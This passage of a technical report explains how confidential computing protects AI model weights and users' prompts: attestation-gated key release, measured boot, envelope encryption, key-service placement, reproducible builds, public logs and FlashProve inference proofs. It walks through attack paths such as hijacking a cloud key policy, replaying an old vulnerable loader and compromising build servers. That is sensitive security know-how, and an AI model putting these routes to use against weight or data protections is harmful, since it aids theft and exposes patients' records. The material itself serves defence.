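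This approach requires more trusted code. The table uses Shi and colleagues' figures for GIFT-CC to total the code the trusted environment would contain if vLLM ran inside it on the same minimal operating system.

| Software in the trusted environment | Small monitor, vLLM outside | vLLM inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal Linux kernel | 1 million lines | 1 million lines |
| Driver for NVIDIA's GPU software | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
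| Supporting GPU libraries (CUDA runtime) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monitor | 5,600 | None |
| vLLM and the software it depends on | None | 3.6 million |
| Known total | About 2.4 million | About 6 million |

The monitor is tiny, but moving vLLM outside removes only about three-fifths of the known trusted code. Most of the rest runs the virtual machine and operates the GPU. Anthropic's loader also has to operate an accelerator, so counting only the loader's own code, and not the software underneath it, would similarly understate how much code must be trusted.

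Still, the line count understates the benefit, because the code that moves outside is unusually exposed and changes quickly. Shi and colleagues counted 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in vLLM and 18 in PyTorch, the machine-learning library it relies on. Their monitor exposes only 32 operations to outside code. An attacker who exploits a bug in vLLM inside the trusted environment can reach the weights and every current user's prompts, whereas with vLLM outside, the same attacker gets ciphertext and can send the monitor misleading requests. NVIDIA's architecture does not cover vulnerable code of this kind, an application that logs prompts, or a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model provider.

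Putting a whole virtual machine inside the boundary can also let administrators in. Many companies manage their AI services with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter a confidential virtual machine and read its data. The hardware keeps out the hypervisor, but it doesn't block access through the management software.

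Their remedy is to attest the AI application as well as the virtual machine and give the keys only to the application. They also disable the operating system's functions for copying a program's memory. In their tests, this did not measurably slow the model compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, and it added about 0.015 seconds to a 1.16-second attestation. However, the application's memory had no extra encryption in those tests, so its protection from the administrator depended on the operating system inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a simpler precaution, in which the virtual machine contains only what it needs to serve the model and disables interactive logins. Any emergency access requires separate approval.

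The two approaches also differ in how quickly engineers can change the software. In NVIDIA's design, a change to the inference server, a driver or the kernel alters the measurement, and someone has to approve the new measurement before the machine can get its production keys again. This matters for software like vLLM, which received about 7,500 code changes in a year. A company would not deploy each change separately, but an urgent fix would still have to wait for approval. With a small loader, engineers can update the serving software as often as they like, and only the loader and the programs for the accelerator need a trusted review.

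That review can take a lot of work. For GIFT, developers have to trace how data flows through each kind of GPU program partly by hand, although they can reuse the resulting rules. Shi and colleagues prepared rules for 29 families of programs, enough for common models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and changed fewer than 120 lines in each of the two serving systems they adapted. A company that constantly writes new GPU programs to speed up its models would have to keep extending the rules. The method is also less reliable for programs whose source code is unavailable.

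With its small monitor, GIFT-CC handled at most 2.4% less work than the same serving software running entirely inside a trusted environment. Compared with no hardware protection, it handled up to 10.7% less, mostly because of the encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU. The tests used a single H100 and models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how much a leading model spread over many chips would slow down.

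The small loader is the better choice for a developer protecting its own weights. The developer changes its serving software constantly and has the engineers to review accelerator programs, and the API server never handles the weights. The hospital might reasonably prefer the whole engine, since it could run existing software and encrypt its records all the way to the model. GIFT-CC suggests that a small trusted program can offer the hospital the same end-to-end privacy, but somebody has to maintain the rules, and the hospital's own devices have to tokenise the requests.

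## How does the loader prove what it is and obtain the keys?

The trusted environment starts without keys, whether it holds a small loader or a whole serving engine, because the host can read the file it starts from. A key service has to send the key to the weights afterwards, over a network the attacker may control. The service cannot inspect the machine directly, so before sending the key it needs evidence that the request comes from the genuine loader and not a modified copy.

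### Measured boot

When a computer starts, its firmware, a small program built into the machine, starts the operating system's kernel, which then starts the loader. Under *measured boot*, each of these stages hashes the next one before running it and records the hash in a register, a small piece of memory in protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this hardware as a Trusted Platform Module, a security component whose register values go into the attestation document.

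Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only add to what is already there, by this rule:

new register = H(old register ‖ hash of the next component)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at a known value, usually zero. With firmware F, kernel K and loader L, the register takes three values in turn:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))
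- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(K))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(L))

If an attacker alters only the kernel, R₁ stays the same, but H(K) changes, so R₂ changes. R₃ is computed from R₂, so it changes too, even though the loader is the same.

A toy version with two-digit numbers is easy to check by hand. Suppose H joins the old register value and the component's hash, in that order, into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. For the original kernel, the old register value is 12 and the hash is 34, so H divides 1234 by 97 and returns the remainder, 70.

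| Component | Original hash | Register | Hash with altered kernel | Register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 34 | 70 | 35 | 71 |
| Loader | 56 | 72 | 56 | 75 |

The order matters as well. If the original loader ran before the original kernel, the register would end at 19 instead of 72.

The toy function would be useless in practice because an attacker who had altered the kernel could also write a loader whose hash was 53, which would bring the register back to 72. Real systems use functions such as SHA-384, whose outputs are 384 bits long, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a component that cancels out an earlier change.

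An altered kernel could record the genuine loader's hash and then run something else. But the firmware hashes the kernel before running it, so the register would already reflect the alteration. The kernel cannot erase that record without restarting the machine, which would begin the measurements again.

The firmware must also be measured, and no earlier software can do it, so designers put this first step in hardware, which they call the *root of trust*. The cloud firm must guarantee that the hardware records measurements correctly and that nobody has obtained its signing key.

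### Key release, step by step

Register values alone don't prove to a key service that a loader is genuine, because an attacker could copy them from a genuine loader and send them from a doctored one. The key-release protocol therefore ties the values to one request and one recipient. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, with a challenge and a revocation check from the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard published in 2026.

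1. The loader generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The private key never leaves the trusted environment.
2. The key service sends a *challenge*, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The loader passes the challenge and its public key to the hardware. The hardware puts them into an attestation document beside the measurements and signs the document.
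4. The key service checks the signature and the chain of certificates that links it to the hardware's maker or operator. It also checks that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the measurements are on its approved list, and that debugging is off.
5. If every check passes, the key service encrypts the *data key*, which unlocks the weights, with the public key from the document and sends it back.
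6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host carries all these messages, so an attacker there can read, delay or replace them. Sending an old attestation document fails because it contains the wrong challenge. Replacing the loader's public key with the attacker's own invalidates the signature. The attacker could have a modified loader forward the challenge to a genuine loader, but the key service would then encrypt the data key for the genuine one. An attacker who copies the reply can't decrypt it without the genuine loader's private key.

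The protocol is secure only if the code that performs the checks is correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service verifies signatures incorrectly, an attacker could replace the loader with a malicious program and still pass attestation.

The loader must also verify that it is talking to the real key service. It normally does this through TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and a loader that failed to check the service's TLS certificate could accept an impostor. The impostor could not extract the real data key from an exchange like the one above, but it could send its own key, and the host could supply a different model encrypted with that key. The hospital's records would then go through a model the attacker chose, which might produce false summaries.

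Systems that put the whole serving engine inside the trusted environment use much the same exchange. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a program called an attestation agent runs inside the virtual machine and contacts the key service when the AI software needs a key.

### Software and weights that arrive after launch

In the most common setup, an attestation covers only what the hardware measured when the virtual machine started. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains how this caused trouble in the company's confidential Kubernetes product. Each virtual machine starts before it receives its application programs, and nobody knows in advance which programs will run there. The measurement therefore includes the Kubernetes component that launches the programs but not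 the programs themselves.

Two different programs on the same machine therefore have the same attestation. If the key service checked only the launch measurements, either program could get keys meant for the other. The key service also can't rely on Kubernetes to identify the program making the request, because the company treats Kubernetes' management software as a possible attacker.

Confidential AI's remedy uses REPORT_DATA, a field in the attestation document that can hold information from after the launch. The company uses this field to tie a request to the identity of the program making it. Its system does not release the key to a different program, or to the right program started with different settings, because a single option could, for example, make a server log every prompt.

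Anthropic's loader has a similar gap by design, since its measurement cannot cover the accelerator programs that arrive after it starts. The key service therefore also relies on the build server that signs those programs. Someone who stole the signing key could run new code on the accelerator without changing the loader's measurement.

The weights also arrive late, so a hospital that checked only the software would not know if the service had replaced the model with a cheaper or altered one. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI software, addresses this in its Modelwrap system with dm-verity, which Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. dm-verity builds a *hash tree*. It divides the data into blocks and hashes each one, then groups the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, until it reaches a single *root hash* that changes if any block changes.

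The machine can check each block as it reads it, so it does not have to hash the whole model before starting. With 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block holds 128 hashes, and four layers of hashes can cover 1 TB of weights. Tinfoil argues that weights suit the technique because, like an operating system's files, they are large and do not need to change while the model runs.

Putting the root hash into the launch measurement would tie a trusted environment to one model. Anthropic's design avoids this so that one loader can serve many models. A generic loader could instead calculate or check the root hash after it starts and report the hash with its public key. The hospital would then see which loader was running and which weights it had loaded.

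### Envelope encryption

*Envelope encryption* lets a key service protect the weights without handling them. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts, or *wraps*, the data key with a second key, the key encryption key. The wrapped data key can be kept in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights, while the key encryption key stays in the key service.

The loader sends the key service one additional message containing its attestation document and the wrapped data key. If the checks succeed, the key service unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the loader's public key. A data key is typically only 32 bytes, so a small key service can control access to very large models.

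This arrangement also lets the owner replace the key encryption key without re-encrypting the weights, by wrapping the same 32-byte data key with the new key. But if the data key itself leaks, the owner has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, and a thief who already copied the old encrypted weights could still read them with the leaked key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that weights are large enough to run into limits that most uses of encryption never reach. AES-GCM, a common cipher that both hides data and detects changes to them, is an example. It processes data in blocks of 16 bytes and numbers the blocks of each message with a 32-bit counter. The counter has 2³² possible values, so one message can hold about 2³² × 16 bytes, or 64 GiB. (The exact limit is 32 bytes lower because two counter values are unavailable for data.)

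A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 1 TB:

- 500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes
- 64 GiB = 68,719,476,736 bytes
- 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,736 ≈ 14.6

The owner therefore has to encrypt the model in at least 15 pieces. If software ignored the limit and let the counter restart, AES-GCM would encrypt two different blocks with the same pseudorandom bits. An attacker could then combine the encrypted blocks to cancel out those bits, leaving the difference between the original blocks.

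The same thing happens if two pieces share both a key and a *nonce*, a number that must be different for every message under that key. Encrypting many models with one key makes such mistakes more likely. Many ciphers also limit how much one key can safely encrypt, and even encrypting the same weights again counts towards that limit.

In practice an engineer would probably use far more than 15 pieces. AES-GCM uses a short tag calculated over a whole message to detect tampering, so the loader should not use any part of a 64 GiB piece until it has read and checked all of it. Pieces of 64 MiB would need 14,902 tags for the same model but would let the loader check the weights as they arrived. Each tag should also cover the model's name and the piece's position. Otherwise a hostile host could rearrange the pieces or mix pieces from two models, and every piece would still pass its check.

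### Checking the loader before sending a prompt

If the hospital encrypts its records end to end, its software can run the same checks as the key service, from the fresh challenge to the debug setting, before it uses the loader's public key.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) uses the term *mutual attestation* for two checks of the environment, one by the model owner before releasing the key to the weights and one by the user before sending data. In Red Hat's account of work with the Tinfoil community, both checks succeed before the weights load. A service with thousands of users could hardly work that way, since most of them arrive long after the model has started. Such a service would more naturally check the environment once for the weights and again for each user's session.

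The company and the hospital don't have to accept the same software. The company might approve a loader that protects its weights but logs every prompt, and the hospital should refuse to use it. The hospital therefore needs its own list of acceptable measurements and some reason to believe that the measured code is safe.

The hospital also needs trustworthy software to make the check. If its staff used a web page supplied by the cloud firm, the firm could change the page to skip the check and display a reassuring message. A program that the hospital installed and controlled itself would be safer.

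In the system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the hospital would need equally good evidence about the API server.

### Where should the key service run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that controls the weights.

| Location | Who could misuse it | Main practical difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud firm's own key service, in the model owner's account | The cloud firm, or anyone who can edit the account's key rules | Securing the account and trusting the cloud firm |
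| A machine that the model owner controls | An administrator of that machine, or an intruder | Building a secure key service that checks attestations correctly |
| Inside the trusted environment, beside the loader | Someone who breaks into the trusted environment | Preserving the keys when the machine restarts |

The cloud firm's own key management service is the most convenient option. Some of these services can already recognise attestations from the same firm's trusted environments. A good one never releases a key, and only carries out specific operations, such as decryption, for those its rules allow. This protects the key from being copied, but a thief who gains permission to use the key doesn't need to know it.

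Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. They then edit the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and ask Amazon's key service to do it. Because the attack doesn't involve the loader, it would work even if the loader's code had no flaws and the hardware was secure.

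Anyone allowed to edit the rules can in effect decrypt the weights, so the owner has to protect that permission as carefully as the key. An attacker could get an account with that permission by, for example, tricking an employee, compromising a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider. Requiring a second person to approve every change would at least stop an attacker from changing the rules with one stolen account.

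These precautions don't stop the cloud firm itself, which has physical and network access to the key service and might be able to bypass the rules. A model owner that distrusts the cloud firm would gain little by encrypting the weights and leaving the key with the same firm.

A machine under the owner's control avoids this problem because the cloud administrator can no longer edit the policy. But someone still has to approve new versions of the loader, and an intruder who captures that person's account can approve a malicious one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the owner's machine removes the risk of an attacker editing the policy therefore seems too strong. The owner also has to write or adapt the key service, protect its keys and secure the connection to it over an outside network.

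Confidential AI's design puts the key service in its own confidential virtual machine. This should stop the administrator of the underlying computer from reading the keys in memory, but the owner still has to decide who may change the rules for releasing them.

The strictest design places the key service inside the same trusted environment as the loader. The environment generates the key and never releases it, which RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require. However, some environments based on virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. Engineers can keep the key in the environment's encrypted memory and leave the machine running continuously, but a power cut would destroy the key. Without another copy of the key, even the owner of the weights could not decrypt them.

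Several machines could each hold the key and pass it to a restarted machine after checking its attestation. This would make accidental loss of the key less likely, but it would add code that handles the key and give an attacker more machines to target.

For a company whose model runs on a cloud it doesn't trust or in a customer's building, a key service on its own machine is probably the best starting point. The cloud firm's key service is reasonable if the company already trusts that firm and is mainly worried about intruders in the serving software. A key service inside the loader's environment makes sense for the most valuable models, if the engineers can safely recover from a restart.

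### Old loaders with working keys

A correct policy can become dangerous without anyone editing it. Suppose the owner finds that a bug in version 1 of the loader lets the host run commands inside the trusted environment. Engineers fix it in version 2, add the new measurement to the key service's approved list and replace version 1 on every machine, but they leave the old measurement on the list.

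An attacker who controls a host can now start version 1 again, because the file was never secret and a copy is easy to keep. The attestation is genuine, the certificates are valid and debugging is off, so the key service releases the data key. The attacker then uses the known bug to take over the loader and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

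The approved list is therefore only as secure as its weakest entry. If a company released a new loader every month for two years and never removed old ones from the list, an attacker could look for a usable bug in any of 24 versions. The owner has to remove each version when it is retired, or immediately if someone finds a serious flaw in it.

Machines still running a revoked loader version keep the data key they already have, but they cannot obtain it again after a restart. An owner that revokes the old loader before the new one is ready could therefore lose part of its service. Companies need a tested way to replace every loader quickly, which is easier if the loader is small and rarely changes.

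Revocation also comes too late if an attacker has already used the old loader to obtain the data key. The owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but cannot take back the earlier encrypted copy, which the old key still decrypts.

### Logs and an offline key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. These logs should be fairly easy to interpret, because a loader needs the data key when it starts, not for every prompt. If ten machines started today and the key service released the key eleven times, someone should investigate the extra release.

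The log would also record the policy-edit attack if it included changes to the rules as well as uses of the key. It would have to be stored where the stolen administrator account could not delete it. Even then, the owner could learn of the theft from the log only after the key service had decrypted something.

Keeping the key service offline can prevent some thefts rather than just record them. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the service only when a loader needs the weights. An attacker who gained permission to decrypt would have to wait until the service was connected, when staff could be watching closely.

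This works best if the person who can connect the service is different from the person who can edit its rules. If the same administrator account controls both, the thief in the Amazon example could turn the service on. It would also be hard to run a large public service this way, because operators add machines when demand rises and replace failed ones, often at night, and each new machine needs a key. The precaution suits an internal model that a few people use on a fixed group of machines.

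### The Weight Custody Manifest

Companies have so far tended to build their own systems for these checks and rules. The confidential computing company OPAQUE published the *Weight Custody Manifest* as an attempt at a common format. Anthropic has since bought OPAQUE (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026).

The standard is for model owners whose weights run on a customer's machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (23 September 2026), by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, describes a business that wants to use a model with secret weights while keeping sensitive records on its own computers. A manifest stored with the encrypted model lists the owner's conditions for releasing the key. The customer can operate the machines, but the key service releases the key only to an approved serving application.

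According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard binds three things to a particular launch of the software:

- a single-use challenge from the key service
- a measurement of the running software
- a *transport key*, which protects the data key on its way to that software

The processor's attestation must cover all three, and so must the GPU's if the owner requires one. Requiring both makes it harder for an attacker to combine genuine evidence from one machine's processor with evidence from an unrelated GPU. The key service checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it releases the data key.

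Most of this resembles the protocol that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described in 2025. The standard mainly adds a shared way to write down the conditions, so that a model owner and a customer could use products from different suppliers. It also allows the owner to withdraw access later. A key service can refuse the next request, but it cannot delete a key from a machine that already has one, so withdrawing access from a running model would depend on the approved software rechecking its permission and stopping if the check fails.

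OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching output is good evidence that others can reproduce OPAQUE's build. Because both builds came from the same code, it does not show that another company could write its own version from the specification and reach the same decisions.

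The public tests are much more limited than OPAQUE's own hardware runs. The suite contains 91 tests in four levels and uses made-up attestation evidence signed under made-up root certificates. It skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. A separate public demonstration runs the key service and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder instead of a real key.

Synthetic evidence is a sensible choice for testing the rules because real evidence requires a suitable chip, and a recorded attestation would contain an old challenge that the key service should reject. Developers can also simulate a revoked certificate or an unapproved measurement, and run the tests on any laptop. But a key service could pass all 91 tests and still mishandle a certificate from a real AMD processor. Help Net Security concludes that a model owner needs a separate test on the machine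 it plans to use.

OPAQUE acknowledges a problem that would remain even if a hardware test succeeded. If an attacker physically extracts a signing key from a chip, the key service cannot distinguish the attacker's signatures from genuine ones until someone discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

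## How can outsiders tell that the loader's code is safe?

If every check in the key-release protocol succeeds, the hospital knows which loader is running, but not what that loader does. Suppose a loader generated its private key from the time of day, to the nearest second. Its attestation would still be genuine, and its measurement would still match the approved one. But there would be only 86,400 possible keys, so an attacker who controlled the host could try them all and read the hospital's records.

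Somebody therefore has to examine the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for two assurances. *Source assurance* means that every affected party can read the source code, the text that programmers write. *Binary assurance* means that the *binary*, the compiled file that runs, comes from that source code and contains nothing else.

### Reading the code and rebuilding it

The model owner and the compute provider could jointly own the loader's source code and keep it private. The owner could then check that the loader doesn't leak weights, and the provider could check that it doesn't leak customers' data, but the hospital would have to take their word for it. If they published the code, the hospital could read it, hire someone to read it, or rely on other people's audits. They would give up little by publishing it because the loader contains no secrets.

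Reading the code is practical only if there isn't much of it. GIFT-CC, the research system described earlier, has a 5,600-line monitor, which one reviewer could read in six days at 1,000 lines a day. The kernel and GPU driver beneath it would take more than six years, so an auditor would read the loader closely and rely on other people's scrutiny of the rest.

Even a perfect audit of the source leaves the binary in doubt. If the model owner builds the loader, the hospital can't be sure that the owner didn't add a function that copies prompts. If the cloud firm builds it, the owner has the same worry about the weights. A *reproducible build* removes this doubt by making the build process produce exactly the same file every time, on anyone's machine. A check between the model owner and the hospital could go like this:

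1. The owner publishes the loader's source code, the exact version of every tool and library that the build uses, and the finished file with its measurement.
2. The hospital's engineers, or a firm they hire, read the source code.
3. They build the loader from that source on their own machine, with the listed tools.
4. They measure their file and compare the result with the owner's measurement. If the two match, the files are identical.
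5. They discard their copy and add the measurement to the list that the hospital's software accepts.
6. Before it sends a record, the hospital's software checks the loader's attestation against that list.

Step 4 is hard because every stage of the build has to be reproducible. Often, a compiler produces the program, a second tool puts it in a container image with the files it needs, and a third packages that image for the trusted environment. If one tool writes the current time into its output, two builds of the same code a minute apart will have different measurements, and the hospital can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a harmless timestamp or a malicious change.

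When a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analysing the binary with a tool such as BinDiff, which finds differences between compiled programs. An engineer then has to decide whether each difference matters, so this gives weaker evidence than a matching hash. Alternatively, an independent open-source project can build the loader and publish evidence that the binary is sound. This suits a hospital without engineers, but somebody still has to verify that evidence.

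### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Most users will never rebuild a loader. Their software might accept any version that the provider has signed. The provider could then sign a second version that records prompts and run it for one chosen user. Everyone else would get the ordinary version, so auditors would find no sign of the second one.

A *public log* makes it much harder for the provider to secretly give one user a special version of the loader. The provider adds the measurement of every release to a list that anyone can read, and users' software refuses to send data to a machine whose measurement isn't there. The provider would therefore have to list the special version in public. A hash tree, like the one that protects stored weights, lets outsiders check that the provider only ever adds entries. If it deleted one, the root hash would no longer fit the earlier record.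 Outsiders also need to compare root hashes with each other, because a dishonest provider might otherwise show one user a separate log.

The log doesn't prevent a bad release. It leaves permanent evidence of one, which is useful only if somebody examines the entries.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, is the best-known system of this kind. Apple lists its server software in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running listed software. Apple also publishes the binaries, so researchers can examine the files that run on the servers without needing separate proof that they match the source code, although compiled code is much harder to read.

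Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that the protections on Google Cloud were incomplete at the time of the announcement and that Apple planned to add the rest during beta testing.

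Weeks later, an outside researcher showed that code can have a flaw even when its measurement is genuine. Drinor Selmanaj described a flaw in the code that prepares a Private Cloud Compute server as it starts, in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), which his security company, Sentry, published on 31 July. The flaw was a *path traversal*, in which a file name inside an archive places the file outside the intended folder. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that a privileged attacker on the network could use the flaw to write files with full administrator rights. Selmanaj added a settings file that sent some of the server's logs to his machine. The logs contained token counts, timings and request identifiers, but he didn't show that he could obtain the text of prompts.

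The Space Lab also reports that the tampered and clean servers looked the same in every attestation field the researcher could inspect. Other fields might have differed, and he worked in Apple's research environment rather than on live servers. The result is still plausible, because attestation covered the program and the attack changed a file that the program read later. Measuring more of the settings, or having the loader accept fewer of them, would narrow this gap.

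Apple fixed the flaw and paid Selmanaj $150,000. Its openness to researchers helped, since an outsider found the bug and could test it on the real software. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions these servers. Unlike a code review, the audit provides evidence of how carefully Apple follows its procedures.

### Who checks Anthropic's loader?

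In a June 2025 post, Anthropic described a mostly internal review process. Several engineers review each accelerator program, but the company called the loader's own code "signed and reviewed" without saying how many people review it. It did not promise published source code, reproducible builds or a public log.

Relying on a signature from Anthropic's build server is reasonable for protecting the weights, because Anthropic owns them and mainly has to convince itself that the loader is safe. But the signature gives the hospital no evidence that Anthropic hasn't chosen to make the loader unsafe, or been forced to by a government order it has to keep secret.

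Anthropic said it was also exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key services. It gave no details, but an auditor trusted by the hospital might check each loader and control the key to the hospital's prompts, while Anthropic controls the key to the weights. A loader would need both keys to answer a request. If Anthropic released a loader that recorded prompts, the auditor would withhold its key and the prompts would stay encrypted.

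This would slow down updates. Suppose Anthropic has approved versions 7, 8 and 9 of the loader, and the independent body has finished checking only 7 and 8. The hospital's requests can run only on those two. If Anthropic then finds a serious flaw in both and revokes them, the hospital has no service until the body approves version 9. The arrangement therefore needs auditors who can work quickly in an emergency. The audits would also have to cover the API server.

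### Attacks on the build system and on libraries

An honest company can still ship a malicious loader. An attacker who took over the build server could add malicious code after engineers had approved the source, and the server would sign the result with its genuine key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about malware in the template a company uses to create new build machines. By contrast, an attacker who compromises a programmer's computer has to put the malicious code in the source, where reviewers might notice it.

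Attackers can also target the tools used to build the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 Black Hat security conference talk showing that a build process for trusted environments downloaded its tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough control of the network could have replaced those tools with malicious ones.

The loader's file also contains other people's code, such as a programming language's interpreter and libraries. If an attacker adds a back door to a library, a reproducible build will still contain it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries that the loader needs, and auditing those. A company can also specify the exact hash of each library so that nobody can replace it unnoticed, but it then has to install security updates deliberately.

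The table shows how far each check helps against these attacks.

| Attack | Audit of the source | Independent rebuild | Public log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer's computer adds malicious lines | Yes, if reviewers notice them | No | Keeps a record of the version |
| Build server adds malicious code | No | Yes | Keeps a record of the version |
| Library contains a back door | Only if the audit includes the library | No, if both builds use that library | Keeps a record of the version |
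| Compiler adds malicious code | No | Only if the second build uses a clean copy | Keeps a record of the version |
| Provider makes a special version for one user | No | Yes, for users who accept only what they have rebuilt | Yes, if somebody inspects the log |

A doctored compiler is the hardest of these to detect, because everyone who downloads the same copy will build the same malicious file, so their measurements will match.

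### FlashProve: proving which model answered

All these checks concern the software. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that instead lets a customer verify that a particular model produced a particular reply, without trusting the machine that ran the model or seeing the weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

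The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. After answering a request, it generates a proof that the model with this fingerprint gives this answer to this prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check the proof. It is a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that doesn't reveal the secret data behind it, in this case the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. For example, suppose a server claims that multiplying tables A and B, each with 8,192 rows and columns, gives table C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 550 billion steps. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers **r** and test whether A(B**r**) = C**r**, which takes about 200 million steps. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the server didn't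 know **r** in advance. FlashProve needs a more complex method because its checker never sees the weights and a model does much more than multiply tables.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. The prover ran on one H100 GPU and needed about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Help Net Security reports these results:

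| Quantity | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

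A hospital that checked 1,000 such requests a day would download almost 19 GB of proofs and spend nearly six hours checking them on a single thread, which is manageable. The provider has much more computing to do. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the figure of 72 is relative to the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Generating text usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio would probably be lower for a request where most of the tokens are in the answer.

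Progress has still been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to figures from Anthropic in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, so it needs about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

The main obstacle to using FlashProve may be that it proves the output of a modified model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. FlashProve avoids this by using an integer-only version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that the integer version's preferred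 token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

Small differences add up over a whole answer. If the lower rate applied independently to each token, a 100-token answer would match at every position less than once in 1,000 tries. Consistent with this, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or use a test that accepts some deviations, which gives weaker evidence.

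The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for many patient records. Solberg writes that each proof checks only one token by default, though an optional setting applies the looser test to every token in a reply. FlashProve doesn't verify random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, and it doesn't detect when the server cuts a reply short. Solberg's own system, Sable, verifies whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens, including sampling, but its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits only models with published weights.

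FlashProve doesn't remove the need to check code and fingerprints either. The protocol's security proofs are written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statements mean what they should. The proofs don't cover the fast verifier that customers would normally use, although it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. The hospital also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment, just as it does for a loader's measurement, because if the provider supplied the wrong model's commitment, that model's proofs would still pass.

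For the tokens it covers, a FlashProve proof still offers protection that attestation can't, because a thief who stole a chip maker's signing key could forge an attestation but not a proof. The proof also ties the answer to the full prompt. If a compromised server dropped a drug allergy from the hospital's record and this changed the summary, the server couldn't prove that the changed words came from the complete record. Auditors could use such proofs to confirm that a company is serving the same model that outside experts tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a workshop that gave this use considerable attention.

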